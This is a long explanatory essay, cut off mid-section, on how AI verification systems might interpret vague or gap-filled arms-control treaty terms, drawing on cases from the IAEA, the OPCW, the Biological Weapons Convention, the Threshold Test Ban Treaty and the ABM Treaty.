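# How AI verifiers would interpret ambiguous treaty terms, and whether states could limit it

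## What must a verifier decide when a treaty is silent or vague?

Verification is how the parties to a treaty check that the others are complying with it. In arms control, an international inspectorate often does the checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material in civilian hands, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) processes declarations and inspects sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Other treaties assign no one to check compliance, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans an entire class of weapon.

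An AI verifier is an AI system that assesses whether parties comply with an agreement. It may only advise people, or its findings may themselves have effect. No known treaty gives an AI verifier power to rule on compliance, but governments have begun to discuss using AI for verification. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates are building or considering AI tools to handle the paperwork that states send them.

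Any verifier, human or AI, will face cases that the treaty's text does not settle. States write treaties in general language, years before the events they are applied to, and sometimes leave disagreements unresolved in the text. To reach a conclusion in such a case, the verifier must decide something that the states did not.

### From data to a finding

Verification has three steps: collecting data (declarations, samples, images and records), establishing facts about what happened from that data, and making a compliance finding, which is a conclusion about whether the conduct violates the treaty.

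Suppose that inspectors had access to a vaccine plant in a country that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. They use photographs of the fermenters, purchase records and samples to establish that the plant holds fifty litres of anthrax culture and that its staff use some of it to test vaccines. These facts don't settle whether the plant breaks the treaty. The treaty bans agents in quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, and more samples won't show how many litres is too many. Somebody has to make that judgment, and existing inspectorates differ in how far they will go towards making it.

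Interpretation also enters earlier steps, where it is harder to see. One is the largely clerical handling of declarations, the regular reports that states file on their chemical facilities and activities. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a working group set up under the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board, reports that roughly ninety states submit declarations, in six languages. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some handwritten, which staff must type in, and a declaration can run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The group recommended an AI system that would digitise and translate the declarations and sort their contents into a database, with experts reviewing every record.

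Each of those operations can settle a question of meaning. The same compound may have different names in different languages, so a translator has to decide whether two states declared the same thing. Sorting a narrative into database fields means deciding which category an activity belongs to. The group also wanted a search tool that matches by meaning, so that a query about "organophosphorus chemical weapons" would also return entries on "nerve agents". This is useful, and it relies on a judgement, sound in this case, about which terms belong together.

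The IAEA has begun developing AI tools for the same kind of paperwork and follows an "as-declared" principle. Its software preserves the content of a state's document exactly as reported, including typing errors and ambiguities, and a confidence score helps staff find and investigate discrepancies. The OPCW group adopted the principle for its own proposal. The principle prevents a verifier from quietly changing what a state declared, but it does not help the verifier decide what the declaration means.

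### Gaps, vague terms, compromises and doubtful facts

Cases come out open for different reasons, and the reason matters to what a verifier should do.

A gap is a situation that the treaty text does not address. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons. It does not mention their use, although newspapers routinely describe the convention as a ban on use, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* does. The parties addressed this omission themselves at their 1996 review conference (they hold one about every five years), where they declared that hostile use is effectively a violation of Article I, since a state can hardly use a weapon it has never acquired or kept.

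However, a treaty that leaves something out may simply permit it, because states keep any freedom they have not agreed to give up. The Chemical Weapons Convention attaches its strictest declaration and inspection duties to chemicals on agreed lists, and the OPCW group warned that thousands of relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. Making one of them for use as a weapon would still break the treaty's general ban. But a verifier that faulted a state for not declaring one as a listed chemical would be adding to the lists, a power the states reserved for themselves.

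A vague term has borderline cases that its wording does not settle. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This covers a warhead full of spores but not a few vials in a hospital laboratory. A defence laboratory that makes a more dangerous strain to test a vaccine against it is a borderline case. Such cases are common. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) points out that the equipment and processes that produce a therapeutic can also produce a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme.

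Negotiators who cannot agree sometimes deliberately choose words that each side can read in its own way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and its drafters left open whether that allows the police anything stronger than tear gas. After more than twenty years, the parties voted in 2021, over Russia's opposition, for an understanding that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement.

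The talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which Richard Guthrie reports on daily, show how such wording arises. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates in August 2026 argued over a set of biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin. China pointed out that an earlier draft had "endorsed" the guidelines and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran offered "take note", and the United States wanted the sentence removed. The chair defined consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with. Whichever verb survives will do so because nobody had to concede what it meant.

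Uncertainty about facts is a different problem. When one state declares exporting more of a listed chemical than its trading partner declares importing, the OPCW calls this a transfer discrepancy. Everyone may agree on what the treaty requires but lack evidence about what was in the shipment or who filled in the form wrongly.

More evidence can resolve a doubtful fact, but it does little to resolve a vague term, a gap or a deliberate compromise. Someone must decide where a vague term's boundary lies, and a gap needs a rule. If the parties left a term unclear as a compromise, whoever supplies the missing meaning gives one side something it could not win in the negotiations. These problems are also easy to confuse. A reader who does not know the negotiating history cannot tell a deliberate compromise from ordinary vagueness, and a state accused on the basis of a contested reading has good reason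 to say that the facts are in doubt.

### How international law reads a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contain the general rules for interpreting treaties. The International Court of Justice treats these rules as customary law, so they also bind states that never ratified the convention, such as the United States.

Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context covers the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty. An interpreter must also take account of any later agreement between the parties on what a provision means, subsequent practice (their conduct in applying the treaty, provided that it shows their agreement), and other rules of international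 law that bind them. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one, which is why arms control treaties tend to open with pages of definitions.

Article 32 lets an interpreter use the negotiating records and the circumstances in which states made the treaty to confirm a reading reached under Article 31. The interpreter may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a plainly absurd or unreasonable result. Under Article 33, if a treaty is in several languages, each authentic version has equal authority unless the parties agreed otherwise, and the interpreter presumes that they all mean the same thing. If the other methods do not resolve a difference between versions, the interpreter adopts the reading that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

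At the August 2026 session of the biological weapons talks, delegates settled the meaning of an ambiguous term, though in a conference declaration rather than a treaty. In 2011 the parties had encouraged one another to report "at least biannually" on their cooperation over peaceful biology. In English the word can mean twice a year or once every two years, so a reader with only the English sentence would have had to guess. According to CBW Events, people who had attended the earlier conferences knew that the parties had meant every other year, and a 2018 document from the convention's small support office showed that states had in fact reported on that schedule. Delegates then compared the six official languages and found that only the English was ambiguous. The drafters' intention, the states' practice and the other language versions all supported the same reading, and new wording followed.

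"No justification" for peaceful purposes is much harder to interpret. In its ordinary meaning, a justification is just a sufficient reason. The context adds that both the type of agent and the quantity matter. The preamble aims to exclude completely the possibility of biological agents being used as weapons, which favours a strict view of what a laboratory may keep. But Article X favours a lenient view, because it requires the parties to implement the convention in a way that avoids hampering their economic and technological development. Review conferences have reaffirmed the scope of Article I many times without setting a figure. An interpreter therefore knows which considerations to weigh but not how many litres are allowed, and two competent lawyers can apply the Vienna rules faithfully and disagree about the fifty litres of anthrax.

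### Who can settle the meaning

By default, the parties to a treaty decide together what an unclear provision means. Because they made the treaty, their unanimous agreement carries more authority than any outsider's reading. A single party may interpret the treaty for its own purposes but cannot impose its reading on the rest. Where the parties have created no institution, this default remains in place. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers peaceful cooperation, is an example. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security write that, with no protocol and no institutional support, the standard for compliance is up to the interpretation of each state party. A party with a complaint can ask for consultations under Article V or go to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but neither route puts the question before a judge.

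When states do set up a body, they decide what powers it has. They can make it a tribunal whose rulings bind the states in the case, a committee that only gives advice, or an inspectorate that reports facts to a council of governments, which then draws the conclusion. A body that cannot bind states may still shape what a treaty means in practice if states act on its views, and in some circumstances a state's failure to object can count as well. The parties can still correct a body's reading by agreement, but a state that benefits from the reading has little reason to agree.

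An AI verifier would be another such body, or part of one. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, examines a related design, in which AI agents carry out a state's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. Unlike a verifier, these agents judge their own conduct, but they too have to interpret the treaty. The paper considers having them either apply the ordinary Vienna rules or follow special rules of interpretation that states write into the treaty, with a tribunal or arbitrators set up alongside. States designing an AI verifier would face the same choice. Writing special rules would take more negotiation, but only that option would let states decide beforehand how the verifier should handle doubt about the treaty's meaning.

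### How much authority an AI verifier might have

Four degrees of authority are worth separating, since the term "AI verification" can refer to any of them.

1. Sorting data. The system digitises, translates, files and retrieves, and people do all the assessing.
2. Flagging. The system picks out patterns or inconsistencies that deserve a closer look, such as a transfer discrepancy, and a person decides whether to pursue them.
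3. Issuing findings. The system concludes that a state's conduct does or does not comply, and that conclusion goes to the parties as the verifier's own.
4. Triggering consequences. The finding takes effect without a further human decision. It might start an inspection, suspend a benefit or release a penalty.

Existing systems are at the bottom of this list, and the third and fourth degrees exist only in proposals. Besides the document tools described above, the IAEA has an in-house chatbot for jobs such as translation, summarising and data extraction, which runs on site with no internet connection. The agency keeps a person involved in every decision-making task. The OPCW group proposed starting with a pilot on a limited set of declarations under close human oversight. It hoped the resulting database would make anomalies easier to spot, which would take the system into the second degree,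 and it wanted experts to retain final authority throughout.

Treaty-following agents are hard to place on the list. They make no finding about another state, but their reading of the treaty takes effect immediately, because an agent that reads a clause broadly declines to act.

### The American proposal for biological weapons

Trump's announcement of 23 September 2025 did not specify a degree. He said his administration would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan to go with it. The announcement surprised specialists mainly because it came from the United States, which had rejected a draft protocol in 2001 that would have given the convention a verification system, and had resisted the subject ever since.

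Reactions ranged from warm to puzzled. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel reported both enthusiasm and strong scepticism among specialists about how useful AI would be, and found none who thought AI could close the fifty-year gap alone. Some doubt that anyone can truly verify the treaty, because peaceful and hostile work look so alike. Fluegel advised treating the speech as a political opening and worrying less about its technical content.

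The administration explained its position in Geneva on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event on the margins of the parties' annual meeting. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI and other technologies could contribute to "implementation, verification, and enforcement". Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help states fill in their annual transparency reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, help investigate outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. All of these uses involve sorting or flagging. He allowed that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention it when he discussed verification itself in his last paragraph. This account comes from The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a specialist with 29 years' experience of these meetings.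 He noted that the United States had submitted no working paper and that the speakers sidestepped questions from the floor about how to make AI fit for verification. He was unimpressed, but the parts of the speech he quotes support the main point, that the administration did not propose an AI that would judge compliance.

Meanwhile the parties were negotiating about verification separately. Since 2023 a working group has been drafting recommendations for the convention's next review conference, in 2027. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, proposed another group on compliance and verification, which would develop measures, possibly legally binding, that could provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance". The draft tied every measure to specific obligations in the convention. Its verification section referred to scientific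 and technological developments in general but did not mention AI.

The working group missed its December 2025 target and continued into 2026. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". By the end of that week almost all the sub-paragraphs on what the verification talks might cover had provisional agreement. CBW Events records that the facilitator reached the compromise by borrowing language from Article I, which also contains the "no justification" phrase. Old treaty language is easy to accept because every government has already accepted it, but reusing it also keeps its vagueness. If these talks ever produce verification measures, the question of what counts as a peaceful purpose will probably remain largely unresolved for whoever applies them.

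The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to agree on their report that week. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that he also noted the convention provides no way to verify compliance. Agreement was far from certain. An Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 review conference had warned in August that without it the whole process risked "imploding". Even if delegates agreed, the new verification group would, under the October 2025 draft, report to the review conference after next, which the parties expect in 2032, unless they call a special conference sooner.

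### Support or arbitration

Most writers on the American proposal want to limit AI to the first two degrees of authority. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives the fullest argument. It argues that AI should be a support tool and never "an automated arbiter", and that the system should produce leads and caveats rather than verdicts. A flag would start a short procedure in which the state is notified, given the reasons for the flag and allowed time to reply in writing, with consultations under Article V if doubts remain.

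One of the article's reasons is that public data are uneven. In 2025, 113 states submitted the convention's voluntary annual reports, and 74 of them restricted access to theirs. A system working from public material would have little information on those 74 and much more on the rest, so it would tend to accuse the countries that disclose the most. The article also warns that a hostile state could plant false sources for the system to find. Better engineering and fuller data could ease both problems, but a more capable model would not address the remaining reasons, which are political. States are unlikely to accept an unexplained judgement on their own compliance, and many would resist a system controlled by one country or company. The article's proposed remedy is less convincing. Its voluntary one-year pilot would publish policy-level summaries but withhold the code and models, leaving little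 for a government worried about a black box to examine.

Keeping AI in a supporting role makes a misreading of the treaty less serious, because a state can answer a flag before it faces any consequences. But the flags still depend on an interpretation. The article suggests flagging sharp shifts in procurement, or a facility whose scientists abruptly stop publishing. Choosing those signals and their thresholds requires a view of what unjustified biological work looks like. The system's interpretation has much less influence if analysts reject half its flags than if they pass on nearly all of them.

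The IAEA allows no automated decisions on "matters of verification significance", but that phrase is also vague. It clearly covers a compliance finding. It is less clear whether it covers the choice to file two differently named compounds as one substance, and in practice the people who set up the database are likely to decide that before any inspector looks at the case.

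## How have human inspectors and treaty bodies filled the gaps?

Technical staff settled questions of treaty meaning long before anyone proposed an AI verifier. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit on nuclear tests, an accusation that depended on how American analysts estimated the tests' yields from seismic tremors. In other disputes governments reserved such questions for themselves, and some remain unresolved after twenty years.

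### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). The limit was a political choice. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator recalls that his delegation put the question off until the two leaders met. He expected them to pick a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons, because allowing one-megaton tests would have been hard to defend abroad.

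Even a figure in kilotons required interpretation, because neither side could put instruments at the other's test site and each had to infer yield (the energy an explosion releases) from seismic waves. Seismologists measure a magnitude from waves that travel through the Earth's interior, then convert it into a yield using an equation fitted to explosions of known size. The treaty contains no such equation, but its protocol required the two governments to exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, so that each could calibrate its estimates. The exchange was due on ratification, and the US Senate did not consent until 1990.

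American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and had to work out how far the same relationship held in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had its main test site, near Semipalatinsk. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give an equation for each site, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

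- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.1. With the Nevada equation, log Y is (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.69, so the yield is about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. With the Semipalatinsk equation, log Y is (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.2, so the yield is about 160 kilotons, and measurement error could account for the excess. An analyst who applied the Nevada equation to Soviet tests in Kazakhstan would count every test above about 44 kilotons as a violation.

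The difference arises because the rock deep under Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the waves' energy before they reach distant stations, so an explosion there looks smaller than an equal one in Kazakhstan. There was a hint of this as early as 1960. Khalturin and colleagues describe a Soviet blast of 660 tons of chemical explosive, which the Soviet delegation at the test ban talks presented as the seismic equal of a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, rejected the claim because the Soviets had supplied no confirming details. It makes sense now that seismologists know how much the two sites differ.

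By the 1980s American officials accepted that the sites differed and made some allowance for it, but its size was disputed. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, while conceding that the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists disagreed. Estimates based on surface waves put the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 at nearly the same yield, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a country testing up to a limit it meant to respect. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that Washington had wrongly accused the Soviets of cheating because it had not properly accounted for the differences between the sites.

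In 1988 the two governments tried measuring yields directly. For the Joint Verification Experiment, each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September, while scientists from the other country measured the yield on site. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make on-site measurements of the other's larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December.

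Data could therefore show which equation was right, or at least better. A single equation for Semipalatinsk was still an average across the site, however. Ringdal (1989) compared Norwegian recordings with yields the Soviets had released and found that the usual magnitude was biased differently in the north-eastern and south-western parts of one testing area.

Seismology could not determine how sure a government must be before alleging a violation. With the Semipalatinsk equation, a magnitude of 6.0 gives about 117 kilotons and 6.2 gives about 215, so an error of a tenth of a unit in either direction can put a test on the wrong side of the limit. The parties had foreseen some of this and recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but they did not say how large a slight breach could be.

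Daley (2026) draws the same line between measurement and judgement in *Proving the Negative*. In 1963, during talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept rather than a seismologist's calculation. Daley expects a limit on the computing power used to train AI models to raise similar questions, such as how to total the computing used in a run spread over several sites.

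### What nuclear inspectors may look for

The IAEA's hardest question of interpretation was how far its own powers extended. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. For about twenty years inspectors looked almost entirely at what states had declared. In 1991 the agency discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. Checking that declarations were correct had not been enough, so the agency wanted to check that they were complete as well, but governments disagreed about whether it already had that power.

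The model agreement, which a committee open to all IAEA members negotiated in 1970 and 1971, gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material" in a state's peaceful activities. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* argues that "all" includes material that a state has hidden. Laura Rockwood, who wrote the paper, had worked on the agency's safeguards law since 1985 and was defending a position she had helped to build, but she has good evidence from the negotiations, in which the drafters rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that the state had reported.

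Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors repeatedly called for verification of completeness in particular cases. It asked the director general to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory, and later called for the same kind of assessment of North Korea's. In 1995 the secretariat asked the Board to confirm the principle for every state with a comprehensive agreement. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), a post by Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont on Arms Control Law, describes the debate. The United States, Australia and Japan were in favour, while Cuba, Mexico, India, Pakistan, China, Algeria, Turkey and Russia had reservations. Brazil's governor called it "a new concept" that would require states to amend their agreements or sign additional ones. She had studied the drafting committee's records at length and found nothing to support the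 secretariat's account of the drafters' intent.

The Board did not settle the disagreement by a vote. The chair's summary mentioned completeness, and the Board endorsed the general direction of the secretariat's programme. Rockwood treats such a summary as a real decision, noting that the Board had also used summaries to deal with Iraq's and Romania's breaches. Dupont doubts that it could count as a later agreement on interpretation, since the objectors gave no sign of having changed their minds. His argument is stronger on that point. But the agency doesn't need a later agreement if "all" already meant all in 1971, and Rockwood's view that it did is the more natural reading of the text.

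The secretariat was more cautious about methods than about its mandate. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) separated measures the agency believed it could take under existing authority from those that would need states' consent. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a separate, optional agreement that gives inspectors broader access to information and sites. Critics have asked ever since why the agency needed a protocol if it already had the power. Rockwood answers that the older agreement imposes the duty but provides few tools for carrying it out.

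The agency has also read its powers narrowly. In February 2006 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the Board that the agency had limited legal authority to pursue suspected weapons work with no link to nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) quotes his report and notes that member states still disagree about access to places where nuclear material may not be present.

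### The state-level concept

After establishing that it should look for undeclared activity, the secretariat began to evaluate everything it knew about a country, including satellite images and information from other governments, instead of evaluating each facility separately. From 2004 it called this the state-level concept. It could then plan inspections to suit each country. For example, if the agency was confident that a state had no secret reprocessing plant, it could inspect some power reactors once a year instead of four times.

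No one seriously challenged the concept for eight years. In 2010 the safeguards department presented a strategic plan to extend it to all states, and in 2012 Russia objected. Russia and several other governments feared that the agency would make subjective or political judgements about countries. They also wanted to know what counted as relevant information and whether the secretariat could proceed without the Board's approval.

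Rockwood found Russia's change of mind puzzling, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive safeguards agreement. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014) offers some explanations. President Vladimir Putin had told his ambassadors in July 2012 to defend national interests more vigorously, and Russian diplomats knew that former staff of US government laboratories and agencies had guided much of the IAEA's reform. Russia also said that states might mislead the IAEA by giving it self-interested information about their rivals. Hibbs thought Russia raised good questions, but noted that it had itself given the agency information about South Africa and Iraq.

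The secretariat issued an 11-page report in 2013, which didn't satisfy the critics. It then held six technical meetings with member states and produced a much longer document, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). In it, the secretariat promised that the concept would bring no additional rights or obligations, "nor any modification in the interpretation of existing rights and obligations". It also confirmed that tailored approaches were in use for only 53 states, all of which had an additional protocol and had already satisfied the agency that their declarations were complete.

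In September 2014 the Board "took note" of this document, which in IAEA usage means that it received the information without approving or disapproving of it. The secretariat could continue, and no government had to concede that the method was lawful. The promise about interpretation was accurate in a narrow sense, since the agency had claimed the power to check completeness for more than twenty years. But the method used to decide which information matters, and how suspicious it is, affects how the agency uses that power in each country.

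War has since exposed a gap that nobody discussed in these debates. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA said Iran's safeguards agreement required a special report on the affected material without delay. Iran replied that the agreement had no provisions for wartime. The director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections needed no new protocol, but in September he signed an agreement with Iran on practical arrangements. Iran terminated it in November, after European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions and the Board had passed another resolution. In June 2026 Iran was still citing the war to explain the lack of inspections, and it has kept the secretariat's reading of the safeguards agreement from having any effect.

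### When is a breach "non-compliance"?

Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute requires inspectors to report "any non-compliance" to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it and must report it to the UN Security Council. Nothing defines "non-compliance". Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, argues in *Defining Noncompliance* that the word cannot cover every lapse, because the Board and the Security Council would be overwhelmed by trivial cases. He thinks it should apply to breaches with actual or potential importance for the spread of nuclear weapons.

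Four decisions show how the Board has used this discretion.

| Case | What the inspectors reported | The Board's conclusion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, November 2004 | Unreported experiments with small amounts of nuclear material | "Serious concern", no finding of non-compliance | The Board closed its discussion |
| Egypt, 2005 | Unreported irradiation and dissolving of very small amounts of uranium and thorium | No finding of non-compliance | No report to the Security Council |
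| Iran, September 2005 | Years of concealed nuclear activities | Non-compliance | Report to the Security Council in February 2006 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Unexplained uranium particles at undeclared sites and poor cooperation | Non-compliance | Report to the Security Council deferred |

In the conclusion on South Korea, the chair noted that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign of the experiments continuing and that the government had cooperated (IAEA 2004). Carlson compared seven cases and found that all involved undeclared production of fissile material or an attempt at it. This could not, therefore, have been what separated South Korea and Egypt from the five states that the Board had found non-compliant. Those five had shown signs of a weapons purpose or plans to produce more (the Iranian evidence was still under investigation), and some had also obstructed inspectors.

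This is a sensible way to rank breaches, but the Board has never adopted it as a rule. Australia suggested guidelines in 2004, and Carlson reported that Board members had since held only informal consultations about them. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, took a stricter view. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, he considered South Korea and Egypt to be cases of non-compliance in effect, and worried that politics had kept them from the Security Council. Carlson replied that exercising judgement does not necessarily mean giving in to politics, but his account of Iran makes that harder to believe. He thought that Iran's non-compliance had been clear in 2003, and that the Board delayed because it feared that Iran would stop cooperating or leave the treaty, or that the Security Council would fail to agree on a response.

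The agency can also use milder words than "non-compliance". In 2007 Iran stopped applying a rule that required it to give the agency designs of new nuclear facilities as soon as it decided to build them, saying it had reverted to an older rule that required them only 180 days before nuclear material was brought in. Its agreement did not allow it to make that change alone. In 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser called this "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but found it difficult to conclude that it was in itself non-compliance or a breach. Later that year the Board used the same phrase for Iran's failure to report the enrichment plant at Fordow, again without a formal finding. The agency could therefore criticise Iran without starting the procedure in Article XII.C.

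The June 2025 finding relied heavily on Iran's failure to cooperate. Inspectors had found uranium particles at three undeclared locations and received a plausible explanation for only one of them. Grossi told the Board that Iran had repeatedly given no answer or no technically credible one, and had tried to clean up the sites. The Board voted 19 to 3 for a finding of non-compliance, with 11 abstentions and Russia and China among those opposed. Iran announced a new enrichment plant the same day, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The Board had put off its report to the Security Council to leave time for diplomacy, and a year later it still said it stood ready to decide the report's timing and content.

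### Naming the attacker

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW a clear role in finding out whether someone had used chemical weapons, but it was less clear whether the organisation could say who had used them. An annex requires inspectors to report any information that could help to identify the origin of a weapon, but it does not require them to name the state responsible.

In Syria, an OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed chemical attacks without assigning blame, and for two years a joint body with the United Nations identified those responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of that body in November 2017. Britain then proposed that the OPCW's secretariat identify attackers itself. Al-Bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018) reports that a special session of the parties approved the proposal in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, more than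 the two-thirds it needed. Syria opposed it, and Russia and Iran tried to obstruct it. Russia argued that the decision went beyond the convention and intruded on the authority of the Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

The secretariat gained the power to assign responsibility because states voted for it. It set up an investigation team, whose first report, in April 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for attacks in 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to respond satisfactorily, and Syria did not. In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions (The Trench, *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on 'Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons'*, 2021). It was the first suspension in the organisation's history, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).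 The organisation's experts had previously reported only what happened, but their findings now, in effect, helped decide which state would lose its vote. The penalty still required a decision by elected officials and diplomats.

### Chemicals for the police

In 2021, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention settled part of the deliberate ambiguity over "law enforcement" when they voted on chemicals that act on the central nervous system. In 2002, Russian forces had pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could say this was law enforcement, which the convention allows.

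The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that central nervous system-acting chemicals are not riot control agents, whose effects are a temporary irritation of the senses. It also warned that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, because the dose is uneven, people react differently and the chemical has to work fast. The legal question remained open, since the exemption for law enforcement might still cover more than riot control. The states decided that question in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), under which aerosolised use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

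The decision was carefully drafted to cover only aerosols used for law enforcement, leaving other permitted purposes unaffected. It ties the understanding to the current state of science and asks the advisory board to keep the subject under review. It also links the understanding to the convention's existing requirement that the types and quantities of a chemical fit its permitted purpose, so its supporters could say they were explaining the text rather than adding to it.

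OPCW (2021) listed 52 co-sponsors for the decision, which passed by 85 votes to 10. The US State Department, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, said that countries could no longer hide offensive work behind law enforcement. Russia, China and Iran were among the opponents. Their best legal argument was that the convention has its own amendment process, which a majority could bypass by adopting "understandings" that take away a freedom the text had given every party. This argument has some force because, under the Vienna rules, a later agreement on interpretation needs the agreement of all the parties, and 85 is well under half of the convention's 193. A court might still give the decision weight, but a state that voted no has grounds to deny that it is bound.

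### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. To stop either side from disguising such a defence, it prohibited giving other missiles and radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define the phrase. Air defence radars also track fast objects, so it was unclear how much of their ordinary work would count as such testing.

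In the mid-1970s American intelligence saw a Soviet air defence radar operating during missile tests, and Washington raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body the treaty had created for such questions. On 1 November 1978 the two sides reached an agreed statement that excluded radars used only as instruments for testing weapons. Each side's commissioner added an explanation. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) gave the American position on where such radars could be located. Phased-array radars rated above three million watt-square metres (power multiplied by antenna area) had to stay at agreed test ranges, while some weaker ones could go anywhere. A missile that merely crossed a radar's field of view would not count as a test. The Soviet commissioner made matching points.

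The parties continued to refine the phrase. In a common understanding of June 1985, the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) recorded that neither side would launch long-range missiles towards a test range, or interceptors from it, while air defence equipment was operating there. In 1997 the United States and Russia tried to distinguish defences against long-range missiles from defences against shorter-range ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second would fall outside the treaty if neither side tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or further than 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, each country would still judge its own compliance, subject to the same limits on targets. The agreement never came into force.

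A much worse dispute over a different part of the treaty began in October 1985, when the Reagan administration announced a new reading that would allow more testing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, its programme for defending against missiles, partly from space. Article V of the treaty banned developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems. Under Agreed Statement D, an attached text, the two sides would discuss specific limits in the commission if either created systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

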